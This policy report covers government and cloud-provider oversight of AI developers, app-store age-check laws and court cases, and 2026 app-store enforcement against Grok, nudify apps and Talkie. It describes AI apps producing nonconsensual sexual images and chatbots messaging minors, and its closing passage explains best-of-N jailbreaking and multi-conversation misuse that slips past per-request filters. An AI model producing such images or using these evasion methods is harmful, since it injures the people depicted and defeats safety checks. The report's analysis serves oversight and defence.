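Governments buy AI too, but their purchasing rules should be considered separately from those of private gatekeepers, because a government can use a contract to pursue a policy that it has not put into law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", which he called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, including their acceptable-use policies. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these rules concern a model's behaviour, but a president chose that behaviour. A private buyer like Microsoft mainly protects its own data,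 reputation and legal position, so its requirements help the people a supplier's AI might harm only as far as their interests coincide with Microsoft's.

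## 2024 to 2026: Governments try to enlist cloud providers and app stores

Governments can also influence AI companies they don't buy from by requiring cloud providers or app stores to check their customers. Officials sometimes only send letters, as several did about deepfake apps, but companies can ignore letters. From 2021 the US government worked on a rule that would require cloud companies to check their customers, and from 2025 Australia and several American states imposed a similar duty on app stores. By December 2026 the cloud rule still seemed to be only a proposal, while some of the app-store requirements were in force.

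### Cloud companies as go-betweens

In March 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and the developers of frontier models. Training such a model takes so much computing that only a few companies can supply it. A regulator could therefore deal with a handful of providers, and each provider could identify the relevant customers by how much computing they used. The proposal gives providers four roles.

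| Role | What the provider would do | What was feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect model weights, code and training data from theft | Enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but not well-resourced expert attackers |
| Record keeping | Keep high-level records of who used how much computing | Providers already kept most of these records |
| Verification | Confirm who customers are and check that their computing matches what they declared | Likely to work for identity and for the type and size of a job, but not for its contents |
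| Enforcement | Slow, pause or cut off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but impossible for one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

A cloud provider can calculate the most computing that any single job on a large rented cluster could have used, even if the developer declares that it is training several small models. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed in use and the rental time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold for a training run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, so very few customers would need a closer look.

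The provider would then examine how the chips behave. Training one very large model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging data with one another in regular patterns and sending little to the internet. If the chips behave like this, the developer's declaration about several small models looks doubtful, and the provider can ask for an explanation or tell the regulator.

In one study, software trained on data from an MIT supercomputer identified AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned against relying on that figure, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

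Customers can fake a name or address fairly easily, but they can hardly alter the provider's record of which chips they rented and for how long. *Confidential computing*, which uses a protected area of a chip, might eventually let a customer prove one fact about a computing job, such as whether it included a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

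A developer could also split a training run among several providers to keep each part below the threshold. Heim and colleagues thought this would be hard if the threshold was set just above the computing used to train the largest existing models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so the developer would have to find more than ten large providers. They acknowledged that new hardware or methods could undermine this argument, which holds only while better models need much more computing to train.

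The paper presents the scheme as a concept that still needed work, especially on international law. If one country acted alone, customers and risky projects might move abroad. The scheme would also not cover nudify apps, which need too few chips to come near the threshold.

### The identity-check rule

The US government began working on checks on cloud customers before it was worried about AI models. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which the law firm Wiley described in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021). The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. The Record explained that such a server gives an attacker a US internet address, and that the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks.

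Three years later came the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that combined the 2021 order with Executive Order 14110. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to do the following:

- verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure that foreign resellers did the same
- report to the department when a deal could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks
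- restrict accounts when the department found a pattern of malicious use by a particular foreign person or from a particular country

Providers would also have had to certify their compliance every year, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements*. They could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they already had a good programme against abuse.

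The checks would have been new for many providers. When the department consulted the industry in 2021, it learned that providers had no standard questions for new customers and usually asked for an email address and a payment method.

Cloud companies objected to the cost and said skilled attackers would get past the checks with false documents. NetChoice, a technology trade association, added that the rule could help foreign competitors. Microsoft, however, had called for customer checks in 2023.

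The objections are stronger against the identity checks than against the AI reports. A hacker who wants one cheap server can probably get a convincing false passport, and checking every small foreign account would be expensive. A customer renting tens of thousands of chips is much harder to disguise, and a provider can afford to investigate it as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client. Heim and colleagues recommended concentrating on these few large customers, including American ones, which the rule left out. They also pointed out that the rule gave nobody the power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

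Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the specific basis for the AI reports. The 2021 order, which Trump had also signed, still supported the identity checks, but the Department of Commerce does not seem to have finished the rule requiring them. AGORA's database lists the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal. In 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still described the final version as pending. Providers would have a year to comply once it was issued.

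VOVE ID argues that customer checks are now required another way, through the conditions on licences to export advanced chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. But export conditions are a poor substitute for the cloud rule, because they don't cover a foreign customer who rents the same chips in an American data centre.

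The prospect of a rule does not appear to have led providers to ask customers for more information. Microsoft, for example, stopped requiring a registration form for most Azure OpenAI models during these years.

### Laws that make app stores check ages

Utah passed the first American law of this type in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. These laws apply to almost every app in a store, including AI chatbots.

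Suppose a 14-year-old in Texas gets a new phone and wants a companion chatbot. The Texas law, the App Store Accountability Act, requires these steps:

1. The store verifies her age by what the act calls a "commercially reasonable" method and places her in the range from 13 to 15.
2. It links her account to a parent's account.
3. The chatbot's maker gives the app an age rating and explains the reasons for it.
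4. The store shows the parent the rating and asks for permission. It has to ask again for every further app or purchase, because the parent can't approve everything in advance.
5. The store tells the chatbot's maker her age range, so that the maker can apply any restrictions for minors.

If the maker later changes the app significantly, it has to notify the store, which must ask the parent again. This could help with AI apps whose makers replace the model after review. The act counts a material change in how an app works as significant, but it doesn't mention AI models, so the maker would have to judge whether a new model qualifies.

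| Law or code | What the store or phone company must do | Start date when adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, March 2025 | Verify ages, get a parent's consent for each download by a minor, and share the age range with apps | 6 May 2026, with lawsuits by families from 31 December 2026 |
| Texas, May 2025 | Much the same as in Utah, though only the state can sue | 1 January 2026 |
| Louisiana, June 2025 | Much the same as in Texas | 1 July 2026 |
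| California, October 2025 | Ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and share the age range with apps | 1 January 2027 |
| Australian app-store code, September 2025 | Check that users are adults before they download 18+ apps | 9 March 2026 |

California's law is milder because the operating system provider can accept whatever age the person setting up the device enters, and no parent has to approve downloads. But an app maker that receives a user's age range can't claim it didn't know the user was a child. Google supported this law after criticising Utah's.

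Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal App Store Accountability Act in May 2025 to apply similar duties nationwide. Congress was considering the bill that December, according to *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*.

In Australia, industry associations drafted codes of practice, and the national online safety regulator, eSafety, registered them, which made them enforceable with fines of up to A$49.5 million. One code applies to app stores. Others require companies whose companion chatbots can produce sexual conversations to check users' ages themselves. In March 2026 eSafety said it could also act against app stores and search engines that gave people access to AI services without these checks.

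Since February 2026, Apple has blocked downloads of 18+ apps in Australia until it confirms that the user is an adult. The check depends on the app's rating, so before Apple changed its age-rating questionnaire in November, it would probably not have applied to a companion chatbot that was only occasionally romantic.

### The Texas law in court

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple and Google, sued Texas on 16 October 2025, National Law Review reported. A student group brought a separate case. On 23 December, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it as a probable violation of the First Amendment. He compared the law to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could come in or buy a book.

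The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block in late May 2026 without issuing an opinion. Goldman objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that the lack of an opinion made the decision almost impossible to appeal. In reasons published on 4 June, the court described the act as a way to help parents supervise what their children download and buy, and said it expected Texas to win the appeal (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

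Pitman and the appeals judges disagreed about how strictly to test the law. Pitman applied *strict scrutiny*, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. The appeals judges treated the stores' activity largely as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) argued that this reasoning would cover much of the internet, and that Texas had "deputized private app-store operators" to control access to lawful speech. Texas replied that parents were only reviewing commercial transactions that stores and developers offered to their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

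Each comparison fits some apps. A news app is much like a bookshop, and requiring a parent's consent restricts a teenager's access to news. A companion chatbot also produces speech, but it may charge a monthly fee and store intimate conversations, so a parent has a better reason to review it. The Texas law treats the two apps alike, which makes it harder to defend than a law limited to adult apps or paid subscriptions.

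On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to restore the block. WLF's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026), a statement from a legal foundation that had supported the challengers, noted that the order was one sentence long. The order let Texas enforce the law during the case but did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. Swift (2026) reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the judges discussed whether an app store resembles a bookshop or a shopping mall and seemed to be considering whether to send the case back to Pitman. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

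Another case could affect the outcome by changing how the court applies free-speech law to app stores. On 28 October the court's full bench agreed to rehear a challenge to a different Texas child-safety law and threw out a July decision by three of its judges (Fifth Circuit, *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

### What Apple and Google changed

Apple announced a milder alternative in February 2025, while Utah's legislature was debating its bill. Parents could choose whether to share a child's age range with an app, and app makers could choose whether to ask for it. Technology Law's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED* noted that Apple and Google then built software interfaces for the Texas law so that apps could receive age ranges from the stores.

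When Pitman blocked the law, Apple paused its plans for Texas. Many other companies also paused their preparations and had to resume them in June, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Apple began checking ages in Texas on 4 June, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas*.

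The checks cover only new Apple accounts, and app makers have to adopt four of Apple's interfaces, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). A teenager who had already opened an account with a false date of birth could therefore avoid the check. This gap will shrink as children open new accounts, but for the first few years it will include many of the teenagers most likely to want a companion chatbot.

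### Privacy and the cost to small developers

The main privacy complaint is that adults have to prove their age before downloading any app. Apple objected in October 2025 that people would have to hand over sensitive information even to download a weather or sports-score app. Goldman opposes every law that makes people prove their age online.

Supporters answer that an app receives only an age range, and that one check by the store exposes less information than separate checks by dozens of apps. This is a good argument for chatbots and social networks, which might otherwise have to check ages themselves. It doesn't help someone who only wants a weather app, because that app had no reason to ask their age. Australia's code avoids most of this problem by requiring checks only for 18+ apps. California's law doesn't require anyone to show a document, though a child can easily enter a false age.

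Small app makers have a separate complaint about their own obligations. Texas requires them to rate their apps, connect them to the stores' interfaces and report significant changes, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. An app maker that learns a user is under 13 may also take on duties under the federal children's privacy law. The Supreme Court docket for *No. 25A1390* (2026) lists a brief from the Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small app makers and gets some of its funding from Apple.

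A free age signal from the store is cheaper than an age check that a small company builds or buys, so a start-up with a companion chatbot may save money, because it needs to know users' ages anyway. The maker of a calculator app has to do the work of handling the signal but doesn't benefit from it. Lawmakers could have exempted low-risk apps, but then somebody would have had to decide which apps qualified.

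Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the new duties in the cloud proposal might also keep smaller providers out of the market and concentrate power among the hyperscalers.

### Clouds that own part of their customers

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. If one of these developers broke a rule, its cloud provider would have to report a company it partly owned. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, because both companies profit when the developer advances quickly.

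In January 2025, FTC staff found that the three partnerships required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. A provider that suspended its partner would therefore lose revenue as well as reduce the value of its stake. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it could instead have a motive to be too strict.

Banks arguably do a tolerable job of policing customers who pay them, but they seldom own a large share of the clients they report, and regulators inspect them and fine them for ignoring misconduct. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to oversee cloud companies too. They suggested spot checks, whistleblower protection and possibly licences for providers. They also proposed using competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentive to collude.

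The proposal is appealing because a regulator can rely on a few companies instead of building its own inspectorate. These remedies would remove some of that appeal, but they would still be worth having. The largest developers mostly train their models on their own computers or a close partner's, so a scheme without outside inspection would be weakest for the most capable models.

### Competition law and rival app stores

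Apple's content rules are most effective when iPhone users can't get apps anywhere else. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple still checks those stores' apps for malware and some other dangers, but it can't apply its full content rules to them. In February 2025, one of these stores, AltStore PAL, began offering an app for browsing pornography. Apple said it did not approve of the app and blamed the European Commission for making it available.

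Apple also had a financial reason to resist, because it earns commission on sales in its own store. But competition and content rules still conflict, because a nudify app that Apple rejects could move to a rival store whose owner cares less, just as it could already move to a website.

A law can also cover rival stores. The Texas act applies to any website or service that distributes apps to mobile devices, so a new store would have to check ages just as Apple does. The EU's ban on nudify apps applies to the app's maker wherever it sells the app. Competition law therefore weakens Apple's own rules much more than it weakens legislation. If phones become more open, safeguards that depend on one company's refusal to carry an app will need legal backing.

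The stores' rules and the Texas law do not apply to a chatbot that a teenager opens in a web browser. The Australian codes deal with this by placing a duty on the chatbot's provider as well as on the store.

### What the laws took from the private rules

Lawmakers relied heavily on systems that Apple and Google had already built. Family accounts, parental approval of downloads and age ratings all existed before Utah acted, and a state could hardly have created them in a year.

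Lawmakers rejected leaving the decision to parents and app makers. Before these laws, a parent could ignore the controls, a child could enter a false birthday, and an app maker could decide not to ask about age. Apple's conduct in Texas suggests that this would have continued. It paused the mandatory checks when a judge blocked the law and introduced them when the law took effect. Apple had a serious privacy argument for holding back, so this doesn't prove indifference to children's safety. But the stores had not made age checks mandatory on their own, and the state had to compel them.

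The American laws do little about what a chatbot says. A parent in Texas who approves a companion app relies on a rating that the app's maker chose. The maker now risks a penalty for a false rating, but the act does not provide for testing the chatbot, so the ratings are not much more reliable than before, even though they now matter more.

Cloud companies have no comparable American law to follow, so their filters and abuse monitoring remain largely their own choice.

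## 2026: App stores enforce their rules on deepfake and companion apps

The age-check laws left Apple and Google to decide what an AI app may produce. In 2026 both companies came under pressure over how they enforced their rules on sexual images. The first big case concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. Grok has its own phone app and works inside Musk's social network, X.

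### Apple's private threat to Grok

In late 2025, Grok gained an image editor with almost no restrictions, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. By early January, people were using it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and the images spread across X. Estimates soon reached millions of sexualised images, according to a New York Times report that Senator Ossoff's office (2026) later cited in a letter to Apple.

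On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk had dealt with the problem. They wrote that doing nothing would "make a mockery of your moderation practices". *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a press release from Wyden's office, contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps that let people report immigration enforcement. They had removed those apps after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

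Apple said nothing in public. Its side of the story came out in April, when NBC News obtained the reply it had sent the senators on 30 January. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* give this order of events:

1. Apple received complaints and saw the news coverage. It found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines, and told the teams behind them to write a plan for better content moderation.
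2. Musk's company submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. The company submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but rejected Grok again.
4. Apple warned that it might remove Grok from the store unless the company made further changes.
5. After more discussion and more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

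Apple's rules did not mention NCII by name at the time. The company relied on a general ban on "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, and its guidelines also prohibited pornography.

### What the threat added

Apple was one of several organisations pressing Musk's companies that month. The British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing outfits. Outsiders can't tell which demand produced which change. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* says Apple instigated them, but the only detailed account is Apple's own, written to senators who had just accused it of inaction.

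Apple probably added a quick check on the fix to Grok. A regulator's investigation can take months, whereas Apple could test a new version of the app and reject it within days. Apple says it rejected Grok twice, so a first fix that might have quieted the press did not pass app review.

Rejecting an update has limited effect because the old version stays in the store, and people could still download Grok throughout January. xAI could also change which images Grok would generate by making changes on its own servers, without submitting anything to Apple. Rejecting the updates was therefore mainly a way to put pressure on xAI, and the threat of removal was the more serious measure.

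Apple got xAI to fix the Grok app, but its demand did not cover other apps that used xAI's model. In the spring the Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group, tested the Grok app and found that it refused to undress women in uploaded photos. But a different app in Apple's store, which sent its users' requests to Grok, produced a topless picture. The app's maker, based in Tokyo, told the group "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", tightened the settings and raised the age rating from 16+ to 18+.

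Grok was only partly fixed. When NBC News disclosed Apple's letter, it also reported finding dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. There were far fewer than in January, and none of the recent images obviously showed children. iDrop News attributes the drop mostly to fading novelty. That may give the fixes too little credit, since the Grok app refused TTP's requests outright.

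xAI told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits" users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes or undressing real people. If so, Apple was making a developer keep to a rule the developer already claimed to have. Apple also acknowledged that complaints and news coverage had prompted it to act. The case fits the relay account best, with some repetition of the developer's own policy, though Apple seems to have pushed for a real change in the product.

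Google received the same letter from the senators and kept both apps in its store. It may have made private demands too, but it doesn't appear to have published any account of them.

### Three investigations of undressing apps

Grok was the best-known app that could undress people in pictures, but there were many others. TTP published three studies of them in 2026. In each, the researchers gave the apps AI-made pictures of women who do not exist and asked them to remove the women's clothes or put their faces on naked bodies.

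| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the stores carried such apps | Whether search results and advertisements led to them | Whether a 13-year-old could download them |
| Apps tested | Top search results, plus a list from CNBC | First 10 results for each of 7 search terms | First 15 results for each of 14 search terms |
| Apps found | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 135 across both stores |
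| Total downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Total revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed | 27 or 28 by Apple, 31 by Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | 25 by Apple, 6 by Google |

The study *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* appeared in January, during the argument about Grok. Thirty-eight of the apps it identified were in both stores. Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it had begun suspending apps, and Apple warned other developers that it would remove their apps unless they fixed them. Some developers responded directly to the researchers. A Polish company offering a virtual dressing room agreed that its app "should not behave in this way" and released a stricter Android version the same day.

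In April, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reported that the stores were also promoting some of these apps. About 40% of the apps in the top results for the chosen search terms could show a woman nude or scantily clad. Three searches in Apple's store returned an ad for such an app as the first result, and Apple sells and places all the ads there. Google's store displayed a scrolling row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic.

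The April study also offers the year's best evidence that enforcement can make an app less harmful. The researchers retested three apps that had made nude images for the January study. All three were available in April but no longer made nude images, though they would still put the woman in a bikini. The stores' enforcement may not be the only cause, because TTP had also contacted the apps' makers.

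### The accounts of a 13-year-old boy

For its October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, TTP set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts, each for a 13-year-old boy in the United States. One account in each pair had the default settings, and the other had parental controls that allowed only apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds and required a parent's approval for every download and purchase.

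EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the results for each account. With default settings, the boy could get 61 apps from Apple and 47 from Google. With parental controls, he could get 24 from Apple and 51 from Google. Apple's controls excluded more than half of the apps, while Google's made no visible difference. The four figures total more than 135 because some apps appeared on more than one account.

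The researchers also acted as the parent, approving each download that the app's rating allowed. A real parent could have refused, but would have little reason to refuse a photo editor rated 9+, since the store provides that rating as the basis for the decision. A false answer to the rating questionnaire therefore gets an app past both the automatic block and the parent. Purchases of paid features also did not trigger alerts to the linked parent accounts. Apple told the researchers that those purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

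The download and revenue totals come from AppMagic, a company that tracks app sales, and cover each app as a whole. The 5.5 billion downloads therefore include downloads of popular photo editors by people who only wanted to brighten holiday pictures. The October searches included ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor", which would tend to return large general-purpose apps. That is a likelier reason for the jump from 483 million downloads in April than elevenfold growth in undressing apps within six months.

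TTP also used a broad definition that included apps that could add a bikini or lingerie, and it did not say how many of the 135 apps could make fully nude images. Apple disputes some of the list. Its spokesman said certain apps were mainstream editors that "do not have nudification or deepfake capabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage.

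*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. Customers spent that amount on all features of the 135 apps. The stores take up to 30%, so their share was at most about $1.2 billion, and an unknown part of that was related to sexual images.

Even so, a child's account could download dozens of apps with features the stores prohibit or should have restricted to adults. The study didn't measure how many teenagers use the apps, but some certainly do. Bot Mutiny recounts that a mother in Pennsylvania learned in December 2025 that a student had used an app to make sexual videos from pictures of her daughter and five other girls. When she later looked for the app in Apple's store, it was gone, but the copy on her phone still worked and she was still paying for the subscription. The April study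 found an app of the same name advertised at the top of Apple's search results.

### Rule changes and the events before them

From July, officials, researchers and reporters kept up the pressure, and the stores announced new rules as well as removals.

| What came first | What the store did |
|---|---|
| 16 July: San Francisco's city attorney demands the removal of 13 apps | By 18 July: Apple removes several apps |
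| July: San Francisco's letters; the EU's amendments banning nudify apps come into force | 25 August: Google publishes guidance on preventing NCII |
| About 13 October: TTP asks Apple to comment on its third study | 16 October: Apple adds a ban on apps that generate NCII |
| Early November: Wired reports a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites | Apple removes 19 apps |
| November: reports that chatbots on the companion app Talkie sent sexual messages to children | 25 November: Apple removes Talkie worldwide |

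San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters, formal demands that usually carry a threat of legal action. The letters named eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) also reported the demand. Two days later, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) described Apple's removals. This is a clear case of a gatekeeper passing on official pressure, and it shows that a city's lawyer can get results within days with only a letter.

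Google's August guidance was more ambitious. Aquino told app makers to keep proof that the models their apps use will refuse requests for deepfakes and explicit edits. App makers also had to give Google's reviewers full access to every AI feature, including paid ones. Otherwise, reviewers could approve an app without seeing the part that caused harm. Aquino presented these as existing requirements, so some may predate August.

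The request for proof makes the deployer answer for the developer's model. The Tokyo company that didn't know what Grok could produce would have had to find out before submitting its app. Aquino also warned app makers not to rely only on a model's built-in filters, and told them to check prompts and outputs themselves. The store asked for more than the developer might have provided, as the gap-filling account would predict. But most of this was advice for getting through review smoothly, and Google didn't say what would happen to an app maker who didn't provide the proof.

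Apple announced its change three days after TTP asked it for comment. The new wording bans apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and requires app makers to prevent such images and remove any that appear. Apple also tightened its rule against hidden features. Sherman, of the campaign group UltraViolet Action, called the change "the floor, not the ceiling" and pointed out that Apple's old rules already excluded these apps.

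Sherman is right that the ban wasn't new, but the duty to prevent the images adds a little to it, because it gives Apple a reason to act against a general photo editor whose maker never intended it for undressing anyone. Three days is a short time for a company of Apple's size to write and approve new guidelines, so Apple had probably drafted them already, perhaps with the EU's coming ban in mind. The request for comment may have affected only when Apple announced them, but either way Apple was responding to someone else.

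The November network was an early test of the new rule. Wired reported that it linked more than 400 apps and websites, many of them apparently harmless, that offered concealed deepfake tools. The investigation traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026), and Google also removed some. The total of more than 400 includes websites and apps in Google's store, so it doesn't show what share of the apps in its own store Apple removed.

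### Talkie

Apple removed the companion app Talkie from the App Store more over its text than its images. Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*. Apple gave sexual content as its reason. The allegations also involved minors, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026).

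In the April study, TTP had already found Google's store showing Talkie as a sponsored result for a search aimed at sexual AI apps, while rating it suitable for users 13 and over. The app refused to undress the woman in the test photo but put her in a bikini. TTP did not hold conversations with the chatbots, so it couldn't have found the messages that later caused the scandal.

Nine days before it removed Talkie, Apple had introduced its automatic 18+ rating for romantic or sexual companions. It could have told Talkie's maker to accept that rating but removed the app instead, which suggests that it considered the content unacceptable for users of any age or didn't trust the maker to keep children away. Existing users presumably kept the app on their phones, as people did with the undressing apps.

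### The companies' defence

Apple's main response is that developers change their apps' content after approval. It told Wired that this happened with the apps in the November network, which "complied with our rules when we reviewed them." Apple calls the practice a "bait-and-switch" and expels developers who do it. Google says it repeatedly tests apps after release, has reviewed thousands of them for controls against NCII, and bars offenders from earning money or advertising on its platforms.

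Both companies also restricted searches in their stores. In the spring, a search for "nudify" led to undressing apps in both. When TTP ran its searches for the October study, Apple and Google had each blocked that term and three others, and Apple had blocked a fifth.

Changes made to apps after review explain only part of what the three studies found. Some apps displayed their undressing templates on the opening screen, and others complied with the first plain request. The makers may have added those features after review, but a store that looked again would have found them as easily as the researchers did. Google's practice of testing throughout an app's life suits AI apps better, but in October its results were hardly better than Apple's, so either the tests miss a lot or Google runs too few of them.

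Google's spokesman said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, an outside body, sets the age ratings in its store. That is accurate but doesn't help much, because the coalition still relies on answers from app makers. In October the researchers found an obvious mismatch between a face-swapping app's rating, which was for ages four and over, and its advertisement, which showed a woman performing a sex act.

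### The critics' case

The cost of repeatedly testing hundreds of thousands of apps is a more likely cause of the stores' neglect than the income from the bad ones. TTP suggests that the stores may be lax because they profit from both commissions and advertisements. That incentive is real, but the sums look too small to explain much. The apps in the January study had earned $117 million in their lifetimes, so Apple and Google together made at most about $35 million in commission from them. Apple has far more at stake in its reputation, since it defends its commission in court partly by pointing to the safety of app review, as 9to5Mac's *Report claims App Store hosts widespread nonconsensual AI undressing apps* observed. The senators had used the same argument in January, warning that inaction on Grok would undermine what Apple and Google told judges.

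A stronger complaint is that powerful companies get gentler treatment. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* mentions similar suspicions about Meta's apps. iDrop News compares Grok with ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Apple removed ICEBlock because of harm it might cause, but kept Grok in the store while people were using it to abuse women on a huge scale.

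Some facts favor Apple. It gave small app makers warnings in January too, and it removed Talkie despite that app's millions of users. Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* noted that X and xAI were already suing Apple, partly over how long Grok's reviews took. Apple's lawyers therefore had reason to be careful. A negotiated fix can also protect more people than a removal, because removing an app leaves every installed copy working, while a change on the maker's servers affects all users at once.

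That last argument would justify removing Grok from the store first and negotiating afterwards, which is what the senators had asked for. The critics have the stronger case here, because Apple could have stopped new downloads and still insisted on the fix. Negotiating in private also kept parents and the women in the pictures from knowing that Apple itself had found Grok in breach of its rules.

### Who finds the apps

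Most of the removals that became public in 2026 came after researchers, reporters or a city attorney had listed the apps. The main exception is a group of 25 apps in the October study, which Apple had removed by 28 September, about two weeks before TTP asked it for comment. Apple may have found many of those itself, but users' complaints or the San Francisco letters could also have led it to them.

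Apple has the figures that would show how well it polices nudify apps. On 1 April Senator Jon Ossoff asked how many of these apps the company had identified through its own processes, how many it had acted against and how many employees worked on the problem. His office set a deadline of 1 May, but Apple doesn't appear to have published an answer. If Apple finds and removes hundreds of these apps for each one that a journalist discovers, its record is much better than it looks. That is hard to believe, because a small advocacy group kept finding more so easily, but it is possible, since outsiders see only the apps that Apple missed.

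Campaigners have stopped waiting for the stores to improve, and in May a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies (EPIC, 2026). In November senators warned Apple and other technology companies that Congress would act if they did not, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026). That month Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok, over sexualised images made with the chatbot. They did not sue the app stores, which were still offering Grok in December.

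## June to December 2026: The dispute over keeping enterprise data to detect misuse

In 2026 Anthropic and many of the largest American companies disagreed about who should keep enterprise customers' prompts and outputs, and the cloud providers had to implement each new version of the rules. The prompts and outputs are often the only record of what a bank's staff, for example, asked an AI model for. Researchers found the undressing apps by downloading and testing them, but they can't examine a bank's use of a model that way.

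### Misuse that no single request reveals

A content filter judges each request separately, which is enough to catch someone who asks outright for ransomware. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a harder example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question in routine work. Only the combination suggests someone planning a break-in, though an engineer could have legitimate reasons to ask both.

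In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. The attack can succeed even if a filter blocks nearly all of them, but the repetition is obvious to anyone who sees the whole series.

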